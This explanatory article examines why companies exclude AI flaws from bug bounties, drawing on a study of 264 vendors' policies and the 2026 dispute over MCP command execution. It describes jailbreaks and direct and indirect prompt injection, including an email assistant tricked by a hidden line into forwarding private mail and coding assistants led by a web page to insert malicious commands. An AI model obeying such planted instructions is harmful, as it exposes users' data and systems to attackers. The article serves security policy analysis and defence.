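# Why companies exclude AI vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes

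## How a bug bounty decides what counts as a vulnerability

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws in its products, if the reports meet published rules. Google has run one for its websites since November 2010. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products run them too, but many refuse to pay for some or all reports about how their AI models behave. Finding a way to read the customer database behind a company's website can earn someone tens of thousands of dollars, while getting the same company's chatbot to give forbidden advice will often earn them nothing. The companies give four main reasons for refusing, and each resembles a rule that security staff already apply to reports about ordinary software.

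### What the money buys

The company pays to learn about a flaw that its own staff missed and to have time to fix it before it becomes public. Google asks reporters for reasonable advance notice before they publish, and usually does not pay those who publish first. In its July 2024 rules, OpenAI asked reporters to keep the details confidential until it released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after the vendor has had time to respond.

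A vulnerability disclosure programme works in the same way without the payment. The organisation publishes which systems outsiders may test, which methods they may use, and where to send reports. It usually also promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, a promise known as safe harbour. In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required federal agencies to do all this in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, but did not require them to pay anyone. CISA noted in the directive that payment may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but may also bring in more low-quality reports.

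AI tools have since made the second effect much worse. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a flood of AI-generated reports. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that in October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Staff with that many reports need quick grounds for closing the bad ones, and a clear list of exclusions can provide them.

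A company that will not pay for a flaw may still want to hear about it. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA and its partner agencies treat a disclosure policy as the first step for any supplier and a bounty as an extra to consider. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI likewise directed complaints about model behaviour to a separate feedback form and paid nothing for them.

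### The standard definition

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), defines a vulnerability as any behaviour or condition of a product or service that breaks a security policy, even an unwritten one. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, part of a handbook from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses almost the same wording. Both definitions require a breach of a security policy, but not a mistake in the code. A shop doesn't have to announce that customers may not read each other's orders, for example, because everyone assumes it.

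The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly known vulnerabilities, adds a test of harm. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The usual impacts are on confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the system works when people need it). Each entry in the catalogue has a public identifier, called a CVE, so that a vendor and its customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

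These definitions leave open whether a company's rules about what its chatbot may discuss are a *security* policy, and a company can decide that they are. The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign identifiers that they should generally accept a supplier's finding that its own product has a vulnerability.

### The AI failures that policies name

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found only 48 that mention AI flaws explicitly.

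- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For instance, a user wraps a request for weapon-making instructions in a story, and the model writes them out as dialogue.
- In a direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that override those the developer gave the model. A customer tells a travel company's booking assistant to drop its instructions, and it writes the customer's homework instead.
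- Indirect prompt injection involves a third party, who hides instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. An attacker sends an email with a concealed line of text. The victim's AI assistant reads the inbox, acts on that line and forwards private messages to the attacker.
- A hallucination is false output that a model presents as fact. A user asks for the administrator's password and the model makes one up.
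- Harmful output is a reply that could hurt or mislead someone, whether or not anybody attacked the model. A health chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose to a patient who asked an ordinary question.
- Model extraction means stealing the model itself, for example by sending it a great many questions and training a copy on the answers.
- Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. An attacker plants fake reviews where the developer collects training text, and the finished model recommends a fraudulent shop.

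The categories overlap. A jailbreak is a method and harmful output is a result, so one report can fall under both. Piao and colleagues sort the flaws by how the policies define them. Some policies define a flaw by the security goal that an attacker defeats, such as keeping one customer out of another's data. Others define it by the type of attack on the model, such as poisoning or extraction, or by a fault in a feature, such as a hallucination in generated text. Companies accept flaws defined by a security goal most readily and faults in features least.

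### Two reports go through triage

Triage is the first review of a report. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* reduces it to three questions: whether the report is in scope, whether it is credible and valid, and what priority it deserves. Companies' own rules add details that expand these to about seven questions. Two invented reports, both to an online hardware shop, show how the questions work.

In the database report, a researcher found that the order-search box on the shop's website passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of a database command can therefore list other customers' names, addresses and purchases. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used to write such commands. In the chatbot report, a researcher wrote a prompt that gets the shop's AI assistant to explain how to make a poisonous gas from products in the catalogue,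 although the shop had instructed it never to do this.

**Is it in scope?** Staff check scope first to save work. CERT/CC sees no need to judge a report's credibility if the report would be out of scope even if true. Scope rules cover both products and kinds of flaw. Google accepts reports on nearly any Google-owned web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data, but not on sites that its vendors operate, and usually not on companies that it bought within the last six months. The database report is clearly in scope. The chatbot is also the shop's own product, but the kind of flaw may rule the report out. OpenAI's 2024 rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless there was a further, directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. Google's AI bounty, opened in 2025, similarly excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's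 *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Either company would probably reject the chatbot report at this stage. But if the shop's rules don't mention AI, which was the most common situation among the companies that Piao and colleagues studied, staff have to keep assessing the report.

One test is whether the bug crosses a security boundary, a line between parties or privileges that the maker promises nobody can cross without permission. Microsoft publishes a list of these boundaries for Windows, and anything not on it is by default not a boundary. One is the user boundary, which means that a user cannot read or tamper with another user's data without authorisation. Microsoft also lists lines that people commonly mistake for boundaries. For example, an administrator who breaks into the kernel, the core of the system, has not crossed a boundary, because administrators already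 control the machine.

The database report describes a clear breach of the boundary between one customer and another. In the chatbot report, the researcher typed the prompt and read the answer, and no other account was involved. The researcher did get past a safeguard, but security staff have long distinguished between boundaries and measures that only make attacks harder. Microsoft calls the latter defence-in-depth features and does not, by default, issue a security update when someone bypasses one. The CVE Program similarly advises against counting the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. If a chatbot's safeguards are this kind of filter, the report does not describe a vulnerability. However, Microsoft pays bounties for bypasses of some defence-in-depth features that it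 does not promise to patch. The lack of a boundary is therefore a reason not to treat a report as urgent, but it does not by itself determine whether to pay for it.

Bug bounty staff check whether they can reproduce a reported problem. CERT/CC advises analysts to presume at first that a report is credible, try to replicate its main claims, and tell the reporter exactly what they tried if they fail. Google expects a good report to include steps that reproduce the problem reliably. A search box that leaks records will leak the same ones every time, but a chatbot that gives forbidden instructions for making a gas may not repeat them, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance. Staff might enter the same prompt ten times and get the instructions four times, or not at all if the supplier had just updated the model. They also have to check whether the instructions would work.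 Instructions that wouldn't produce the gas are a hallucination, and OpenAI's 2024 rules also excluded hallucinations, including made-up "secrets" and cases where the model only appeared to run code.

Whether a report counts as a vulnerability depends partly on the harm involved. One of CERT/CC's tests is whether attackers gain something they did not already have, and it classes an accurate report with no security implications as a bug report, not a vulnerability report. Google judges impact by what the reporter has demonstrated, not by what might happen. A chatbot that reveals customers' addresses meets all of these tests. A chatbot that gives out a recipe for poisonous gas may not, if anyone can find the recipe with a search engine, because Google (2023) put harmful answers that are already available online out of scope. A gassing is far worse than a leaked address, but it would harm a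 stranger, later, and only if somebody acted on the advice, and the company's data and systems would be unaffected. Triage staff have little practice in weighing harm of that kind.

**Is it new?** Google's rule is "First in, best dressed", so a second reporter of the same flaw gets nothing. To check the database report, staff search their records for earlier reports about the same search box. Deciding what counts as the same flaw is harder with a chatbot. Two prompts may share no words and still use the same trick, and the shop may already know in general that people can persuade its assistant to break its rules. The CVE Program suggests asking whether two problems can be fixed independently when deciding if they are separate vulnerabilities. Two faulty search boxes may well meet that test, but with two jailbreaks, often nobody can tell until someone tries to fix one.

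**Who can fix it?** If a shop's website has a faulty database query, a programmer there can rewrite it in an afternoon so that the database treats whatever visitors type as text to look up, never as a command. CISA also advises suppliers to search for other examples of the same mistake. If the fault is in a software package that other shops use, the package's maker publishes a CVE so that those shops know to update. The shop's chatbot, however, probably runs on a model rented from an AI company. If someone finds a prompt that makes the chatbot misbehave, the shop can reword its instructions or add a filter. CERT/CC suggests passing a report to a vendor for whom it would be in scope, but the AI company has no faulty line of code to correct either. It can train the model to resist that prompt, but a differently worded one may still succeed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*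 distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and call for protections that limit misuse at scale. CISA, however, counts mitigating controls as a form of remediation, so a flaw can be remediated even without a complete fix.

To decide what a flaw is worth, staff first need a measure of its severity. The best-known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an analyst describes the flaw in a short standard form and a formula converts the description into a score from 0 to 10. CERT/CC considers such scores useful for ranking reports. Staff decide the reward separately. In its rules of February 2025, Google offered $75,000 for an SQL injection on its most sensitive sites, $50,000 for one on an ordinary Google application and as little as $1,337 for one on a minor application. The table of rewards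 did not include bad advice from a chatbot. A reporter who also explained the root cause and proposed a patch could get 50% more, or $112,500 at the top rate, while a poor report earned half the listed amount.

The database report would still qualify if the data had leaked through a chatbot, so the involvement of AI is not why the chatbot report fails. Suppose a prompt made the shop's assistant print other customers' orders. Staff could check the names against the database, the boundary between users would clearly have failed, and a programmer could cut off the assistant's access to other people's records. Under what Piao and colleagues describe as the outcome-oriented view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model.

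An AI vulnerability report stalls at four of the seven questions, and Piao and colleagues found companies that cite each of the four as a ground for exclusion. The first is whether the behaviour crosses a boundary or is expected. Skyscanner, a travel site, describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models" (large language models). The second is whether staff can repeat the result, and Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". The third is whether anyone has shown harm, and Asana, which makes project-management software, turns away bugs with "no measurable security impact". The fourth is whether anyone can fix the flaw at all, or fix it one report at a time. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

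## What AI companies' policies accept and refuse

These examples come from a study by Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh, who examined how AI companies' published rules treat AI flaws and how those rules have changed. They knew of no earlier systematic study of the question. An earlier version was titled *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, and the revised paper appeared in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security.

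### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The researchers identified AI companies from product lists rather than from companies' own descriptions, because many companies advertise AI that their products barely use. Gartner, a market research firm, publishes these lists in nine AI categories, such as code assistants, chatbot platforms and model providers. Buyers use the lists to choose products, and companies can challenge a decision to leave them out, so Gartner has a commercial reason to keep the lists complete. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 264 companies, and they classified each by its most significant product. For instance, a company that builds its own general-purpose model counts as a model provider even if it also sells a code assistant.

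They then searched bug bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website for its rules, and checked security.txt, a file that some websites carry to tell people where to report flaws. They found policy documents for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36% of the 264, had no public channel for reporting any kind of security flaw. About 40% of all the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 companies offered little more than an email address.

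The 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws made up 18% of the total. The researchers collected every passage about AI from those companies' policies and divided the text into 422 units, each expressing one idea. They drew up a list of labels, such as "Justifications for Exclusion", and two of them separately labelled the same 100 units, chosen at random. Their agreement was 0.816 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

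kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two researchers would have agreed on 20 of the 100 units by chance, a score of 0.816 means they agreed on about 85. This high score suggests that the labels were clear. One author then labelled the remaining 322 units alone. The score doesn't show whether companies apply their rules as written, because the researchers read policies, not staff decisions on actual reports.

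Model providers were the most likely to address AI. About 48% mentioned AI flaws or listed AI products as in scope, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Among companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues consider this somewhat less worrying than it looks, because many of those products are harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

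### Which flaws are in scope

The table shows the researchers' counts of how often the policies placed each of six kinds of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Across all the kinds of flaw in the study, the policies accepted AI flaws about twice as often as they refused them, by 94 mentions to 46, so companies with AI rules do not reject AI vulnerabilities in general. Most of the refusals, 26 of the 46, were for harmful output, jailbreaking and hallucination, which concern what a model writes or how a user got the model to write it. Without those three, there were 80 acceptances and 20 refusals.

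An attacker can copy a model, which is called model extraction, without touching any customer's data. Piao and colleagues think companies accept reports of model extraction because their own intellectual property is at risk, and they quote Google making roughly that point about its models' architecture and weights. In the two categories in the table that companies accept most readily, the attacker takes something from the company or its customers.

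Because the categories overlap, the counts depend heavily on how each company words its rules. A prompt injection that exposes another customer's orders could qualify under data access even if the policy excludes prompt injection. The row for harmful output is especially hard to interpret. It may combine offensive or misleading answers with a familiar kind of software flaw, output that is unsafe for another program to process. This could partly explain why the policies split almost evenly.

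Companies that accept AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for ordinary ones. Of 33 bounties with public information on AI rewards, 20 used the same reward scale for both. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

These figures leave out private programmes, whose rules only invited researchers can see. The study found ten companies that ran one, and some may pay for findings that other companies' public rules exclude. Private programmes can also pay much more than public ones. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers at least $30,000 for a critical flaw reported through its invitation-only programme and $10,000 for one reported through its public programme, according to *Next chapter*, its July 2026 restructuring plan.

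### How many companies give each reason

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons that companies gave for refusing AI flaws:

- unproven impact: 8
- expected behaviour: 7
- a result that staff cannot reproduce: 5
- low risk: 4
- no possible patch: 2

Low risk is closely related to unproven impact, but here the company concedes that the flaw may matter a little and accepts it. The study's example is GitHub, which accepts some low risks as "a security/usability tradeoff". That phrase comes from the top of GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, a list that covers all its products and also excludes, for example, ways to find out whether an email address has a GitHub account. In this case at least, the company applied a general rule to AI rather than writing a new one.

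The numbers are very small and may overstate how many companies use each reason. Similar counts elsewhere in the paper include several passages from one company, so that nine companies produce 14 mentions of AI products in scope. The 8 for unproven impact is therefore safest read as at most eight companies. One company can also give several reasons. Google objects to jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because a complete fix may be "completely infeasible". Other companies list what they exclude without giving a reason.

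The counts show that companies, some of them very large, have put each of these reasons in writing. They don't show which reason is most common, because unproven impact and expected behaviour would swap ranks if two companies each rewrote one sentence. They also give every company equal weight. Only two companies say that a flaw cannot be patched, but one of them is OpenAI, and other companies build products on its models. The contrast between data access (9 to 0) and jailbreaking (3 to 8) is much more robust, because it would disappear only if several companies reversed their positions.

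### Supporters, silent companies and refusers

The study sorts all 264 companies into three profiles, which it calls proactive, silent and restrictive.

The 46 proactive companies tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, encourage reports and typically explain which flaws qualify or provide guides to testing. They still exclude some flaws but often allow exceptions. Five mention demonstrable harm as grounds for an exception, and four mention a reproducible result or strong proof. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary rules with little explanation. The last eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI problems to a separate form or address and pay nothing for reports sent there.

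The companies also differ on how they treat flaws that their policies don't list. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, describes its categories as "not exhaustive" and invites reports of new threats. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, treats any AI issue it hasn't listed as ineligible. A researcher who finds a new kind of attack might therefore be paid by Hugging Face but apparently not by Atlassian.

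The silent group is the largest, with 115 companies that accept security reports but don't mention AI in their policies. Researchers can't tell from these policies whether a company would accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no AI rules in its policy, yet it patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. Another 49 silent companies host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose submission forms now include categories for AI flaws. A researcher can select "prompt injection" on the form and still not know whether the company considers it in scope.

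The label "restrictive" is misleading for most of the 103 companies in that group, because 96 of them had no reporting channel. The other seven had policies that explicitly refused all AI reports or left an AI product out of scope, and one of these, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. (The paper gives a total of 48 companies that mention AI, but the seven and the 46 proactive companies add up to 53, and it does not explain the difference.) Researchers are therefore much more likely to encounter a company that accepts only some AI flaws, or has no stated position, than one that explicitly refuses them.

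Companies that mention AI tend to have fuller rules overall. In the study, 79% of them listed flaws that do not qualify, compared with 41% of companies that did not mention AI, and 65% stated how quickly they would respond, compared with 31%. A long list of exclusions may therefore be a sign that a company has thought about AI reports rather than that it is hostile to them.

### How the policies changed from 2018 to 2025

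The researchers traced the policies' history through archived copies and the change logs on bounty platforms. They found 205 AI-related changes by 46 companies up to August 2025.

The earliest AI-related change came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana was next, and began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, although the paper gives the month as March in one place and June in another. Either date is surprisingly early, since prompt injection became a common topic only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Three companies made AI-related changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025.

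Most companies first decided which AI products outsiders could test, and worked out rewards and definitions later. About 38% of all the policy changes concerned what a company would accept, and 19% concerned what it would refuse. Both kinds of change often happened at the same time. In 2023, for example, five of the seven companies started to accept AI reports or widened their rules, while four companies added exclusions, such as for off-topic chatbot replies. Companies added exclusions as their programmes developed and they learned what people would send them.

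Piao and colleagues conclude that the policies lagged behind academic research and real incidents. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, for example, but no company in the study explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. This delay is in the wording of policies, however. Companies may have accepted AI flaws under general rules before their policies mentioned them, and may also have been fixing problems that their own staff found.

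### What has changed since the study

The study's data end in August 2025, and at least four of the companies it names have since changed their rules, though not all in the same direction. OpenAI (2026) now runs a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Anthropic has closed its disclosure programme and sends new reports to its bug bounty.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer AI assistant, pays from $250 to $30,000. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, and in September 2025 it removed "Model Manipulation" from the flaws it would pay for, to match its own severity scale. The programme still lists two AI-specific categories, "Inference Manipulation" and "Inferential Information Disclosure", each worth up to $8,000. It generally does not pay for a prompt injection that affects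 only the attacker, a model that only appears to run code, or attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. It also excludes content problems, but asks people to report them through the same portal under the heading "AI derived harm".

GitHub's bug bounty rules now list twelve exclusions for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, up from six in an earlier version. Most of the new ones concern agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools. For example, GitHub expects Copilot's agent to read the files in any software project it is assigned to, so GitHub doesn't pay for reports that it did. A report that the agent reached a secret in another project could qualify. For five of the six new exclusions, GitHub explains what researchers would have to show to be paid.

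The rule on prompt injection is the same in both versions. A researcher who shows only that hidden text can influence Copilot's answers gets no reward. GitHub may pay if the injection exposes data from another project, gives the attacker extra privileges, or makes Copilot act without asking for a required confirmation. GitHub is therefore more generous than the study's description of an unpaid separate channel might suggest, although it still directs reports about insecure code suggestions to an email address.

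GitHub's *Raising the bar*, published in May 2026, explains where the company thinks its responsibility stops. If a user asks an AI tool to read a file that contains an attacker's instructions, GitHub generally treats the user's decision to trust the file as the security boundary. It applies the same principle to people who download a malicious project and run its code. However, someone may ask an assistant to check an unfamiliar file because they don't yet trust it.

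## The reason that the behaviour is expected

A company that calls an AI behaviour "expected" is claiming that the product worked as designed and so nobody crossed a security boundary. Piao and colleagues found seven companies that give this reason, including Skyscanner, which calls some issues "acceptable behavior". Skyscanner is also one of the nine companies in their study that most actively encourage AI reports, so it doesn't seem to use the phrase to avoid the subject.

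On most services, an outsider who can run code on the company's machines has found a very serious vulnerability, because that is often enough to take over a machine. But OpenAI had built a feature in ChatGPT that wrote Python programs and ran them for users in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep a program away from everything else. OpenAI's 2024 rules therefore described code execution there as "an intended product feature" and put it out of scope.

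The rules also explained how researchers could check whether they had escaped. Anyone who thought so had to run a standard command that prints the operating system's name and version, and include the output in the report. If the output showed a system core dating from 2016, the researcher was still inside. Two other signs were an account named "sandbox" and no other users in the list of running programs. The exclusion was easy to apply fairly, because OpenAI had named the boundary and given outsiders a way to test it. (A model can also make up such output, which is a problem of reproducibility.)

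### Where the rule comes from

Security staff were closing reports as "by design" long before chatbots, as with Microsoft's rule about administrators and the Windows kernel. Google's Chrome team does the same when an attacker already controls the user's computer. Such attacks fall outside Chrome's threat model, which describes the attackers the team tries to stop. Someone who controls the computer could replace the browser itself, so no change to the browser would help.

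Small firms have similar rules. PhotonFile's *Out-of-Scope Security Examples* usually excludes anything that account owners do to their own resources. It also excludes disagreements about how the product behaves, unless the reporter shows unauthorised access, extra privileges or exposed data.

Excluding expected behaviour saves staff from handling reports about powers the reporter already had. The rule works best if the company decided in advance, and in writing, which attackers the product should resist. Otherwise, someone may have come up with the "by design" explanation only after reading the report.

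### How to test the claim

To test the claim, staff can ask what the company promised and to whom, who supplied the input, and who consented to the result. In OpenAI's sandbox, the researcher supplied the code and wanted it to run. OpenAI had promised users that they could run code, and other people's only interest was in the code staying inside the sandbox.

It is harder to judge whether an email assistant's behaviour is expected. Suppose a user tells the assistant to forward ten messages to an accountant, and it does. This is expected because the company promised a tool that follows the user's instructions. Now suppose a stranger hides the same instruction in an email, with a different address, and the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. The assistant forwards the messages with the same tool, but the user never agreed to it. The software behaves the same way in both cases, so staff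 can't decide the second by asking whether the assistant is designed to forward mail.

Staff can easily classify a jailbreak as expected behaviour if they consider only the people in the conversation, because the user supplied the prompt and wanted the answer. Anyone with a complaint is outside the conversation, and most companies have made no security promise to the public about what their models will write.

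### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

A 2026 disagreement over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, depended on all of these questions. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have since adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

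Under MCP, a program called a server offers a tool, such as a search of a company's database, and a program called a client connects the AI to it. When both programs run on the same computer, they can communicate over stdio (standard input and output). With stdio, the client starts the server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the program that the command starts.

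OX Security, which sells security products, objected to the step in which the client runs the command. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX's researchers noticed the problem in an open-source project called GPT Researcher and traced it to Anthropic's code. Anthropic publishes software development kits (SDKs), which other developers use to build MCP into their products. The SDKs run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the client gets an error message, but by then the command has run. An attacker who can change the command can therefore steal files or install malware.

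OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival tool, quotes the reply. Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX made these words public. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic had issued no public statement and that its only word on the record was "expected". OX published its findings in April 2026 and says that Anthropic raised no objection.

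Anthropic changed its guidance but not the code. The new guidance recommended using MCP adapters, the components that connect other software to MCP, "with caution", according to SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. A default that calls for caution can be secure only for people who already trust the command they are about to run.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* sets out that assumption. The client and the server may have equivalent privileges on the computer, and the SDK protects neither from the other. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". The maintainers therefore reject reports in which one local program can only crash or block the other. They accept such a report if an attacker can reach the same code over a network or break out of a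 sandbox. They also take no vulnerability reports about their collection of example servers, which they describe as educational and not ready for production.

Many other companies gave OX the same answer as Anthropic. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists rejections from LangChain, Amazon, Nvidia, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, among others, and sorts their arguments into three kinds. Some said their product exists to let users run code. Others said they only supply the connection, so the developers who build on it must secure their own products. The rest pointed to a sandbox that keeps attackers away from other users' data. OX accepts that a sandbox does this but notes that attackers could still use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise their traffic. The company would bear most of that harm, and it can reasonably decide to accept it.

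### The products built on MCP

The advisory also lists CVEs for twelve products that use MCP, and OX rates ten of these flaws critical and two high. One product is Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications. Anyone could register for an account, enter a command in the MCP settings and have it run on the operator's server. The operator had not agreed to run strangers' commands, so this was a vulnerability by any ordinary definition, although Anthropic's code had done what Anthropic intended. Bisheng's developers patched it, but Anthropic and OX disagree about whose mistake it was.

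Patches have been slower elsewhere. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists three of ten CVEs as patched, one as answered with a warning and six as only reported.

Whether a behaviour in an AI coding tool is treated as a vulnerability can depend on whether the user consented to it. In one attack, a developer asks the tool's assistant to read a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and the assistant then tries to add a malicious command to the MCP settings. In Windsurf, the assistant made the change and the command ran without any click from the developer. Windsurf received a CVE. Cursor asks the user to accept the change first, and its makers told OX that the behaviour was by design.

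| Situation | Who supplied the command | What the affected person agreed to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sets up a local tool | The developer | Running that tool | Works as designed |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered | Nothing | CVE and patch |
| Windsurf | The author of a web page | Nothing | CVE |
| Cursor | The author of a web page | One change to a settings file | Rejected as by design |

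OX Security objects that users may click without knowing what the new settings contain or what they are for. This seems right if the tool only asks permission to edit a file, but a click is good evidence of consent if the tool displays the command and explains that it will run. Companies have also not always treated the click as decisive. OX lists an earlier Cursor CVE from 2025 that other researchers reported, and traces it to the same underlying issue.

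### The case for each side

A software developer made the best argument for Anthropic in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article. Someone who publishes a malicious MCP plugin usually writes both the start command and the server it starts. If Anthropic restricted the command, the attacker would move the malicious code into the server. The developer concluded that the companies running plugin marketplaces should keep such plugins out, and that no change to the SDK could do this.

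Anthropic and the other makers also want MCP to stay flexible. bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that a universal standard has to work with tools its designers never thought of, so they avoid strict limits on what developers can do. Products that use MCP can still be safe. SecurityWeek points out that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests.

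The argument about plugins doesn't cover Bisheng, however. The attacker there had no plugin for anyone to install, only a box on a web page. An SDK that started only the servers on a list fixed in advance would have stopped that attack. OX proposed this to Anthropic under the name "manifest-only execution", along with three other changes:

- blocking high-risk programs by default
- requiring developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before they let users or other programs fill in parts of a command
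- requiring marketplaces to check that a verified developer has signed each server

According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all four proposals. The proposals are not equally good. OX itself showed how weak a list of permitted programs can be. The makers of Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had allowed only certain programs in the MCP settings and removed special characters. OX got past this in one step because one of the permitted programs could run other commands. flyingpenguin argues that this result counts against telling every developer to write a filter, but it also counts against putting a similar filter in the SDK. The dangerous mode looks more useful, because developers who need the flexibility would keep it and the others would learn about the risk before shipping a product.

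OX has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it added MCP protections to its own products after the research. Its figure of 150 million downloads overstates the number of computers involved, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. OX also estimated that 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but confirmed 7,374. Its case doesn't depend on these totals, though. The developers of a dozen products made much the same mistake, and OX lists five more CVEs that other researchers found in 2025 and 2026. When that many teams misuse a component in the same way, its design is probably part of the cause.

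Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, has made points for both sides. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, he called the findings "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". But he told Muncaster that the problem looked more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol. He still considered it serious. Nearly every major tool for building agents starts with stdio, and people distribute MCP servers with few checks on where they came from. Because Anthropic won't change the design, developers have to fix the problem in thousands of separate places, and Curran expects some of them to get it wrong for years.

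Anthropic's position is therefore sound for a developer who starts a tool on their own computer, but much less convincing as a description of a "secure default" for everyone who builds on the SDKs. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, but it still maintains the SDKs and could change them. However, the trend seems to be towards leaving more security to developers. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision shifts more security enforcement from the protocol to developers.

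### When the design is the weakness

A product can work exactly as its makers intended and still be unsafe. The standard definitions of a vulnerability allow for this, since they don't require a mistake in the code. "It works as designed" is a good answer to a report of a programming error, but it doesn't show that the design is sound.

In their guidance on secure-by-design software, CISA and its partner agencies ask makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with safe settings on by default, so that customers don't have to find and fix dangerous ones. Wondrasek notes in *How the OX Security audit exposed 7000 plus MCP servers* that OX used these principles to argue that Anthropic is responsible as the owner of the protocol. Under the guidance, a warning in the documentation is a weak substitute for a safer default. But the guidance doesn't require makers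 to remove every powerful feature, and a tool built to start programs can't work without that ability.

The best-known example of a dangerous feature is in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to log events. Log4j could look up outside data named in the text it logged, and its documentation described this feature. In December 2021 the public learned that attackers could make a program fetch and run their code by sending it a specially written line of text that Log4j would log. The maintainers treated this as a critical vulnerability and changed the design.

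practiceoverflow's *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (2026), a newsletter article, compares MCP with Log4j on these grounds. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both features became dangerous when strangers could reach them. However, programs record text from strangers all the time, while a well-built product has little reason to let a stranger choose which command it runs. Log4j's users had done nothing unusual, and many of the developers in OX's advisory had exposed a setting that they should have kept private.

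### What "expected" can mean

Companies use "expected" in at least three senses. An expected behaviour may be one that the designers intended, one that they foresaw but would have preferred not to happen, or one that is just common. A bank expects thieves to steal some of its customers' cards, but the thefts are not a feature of the card. Only an intended behaviour supports the claim that the product worked as designed.

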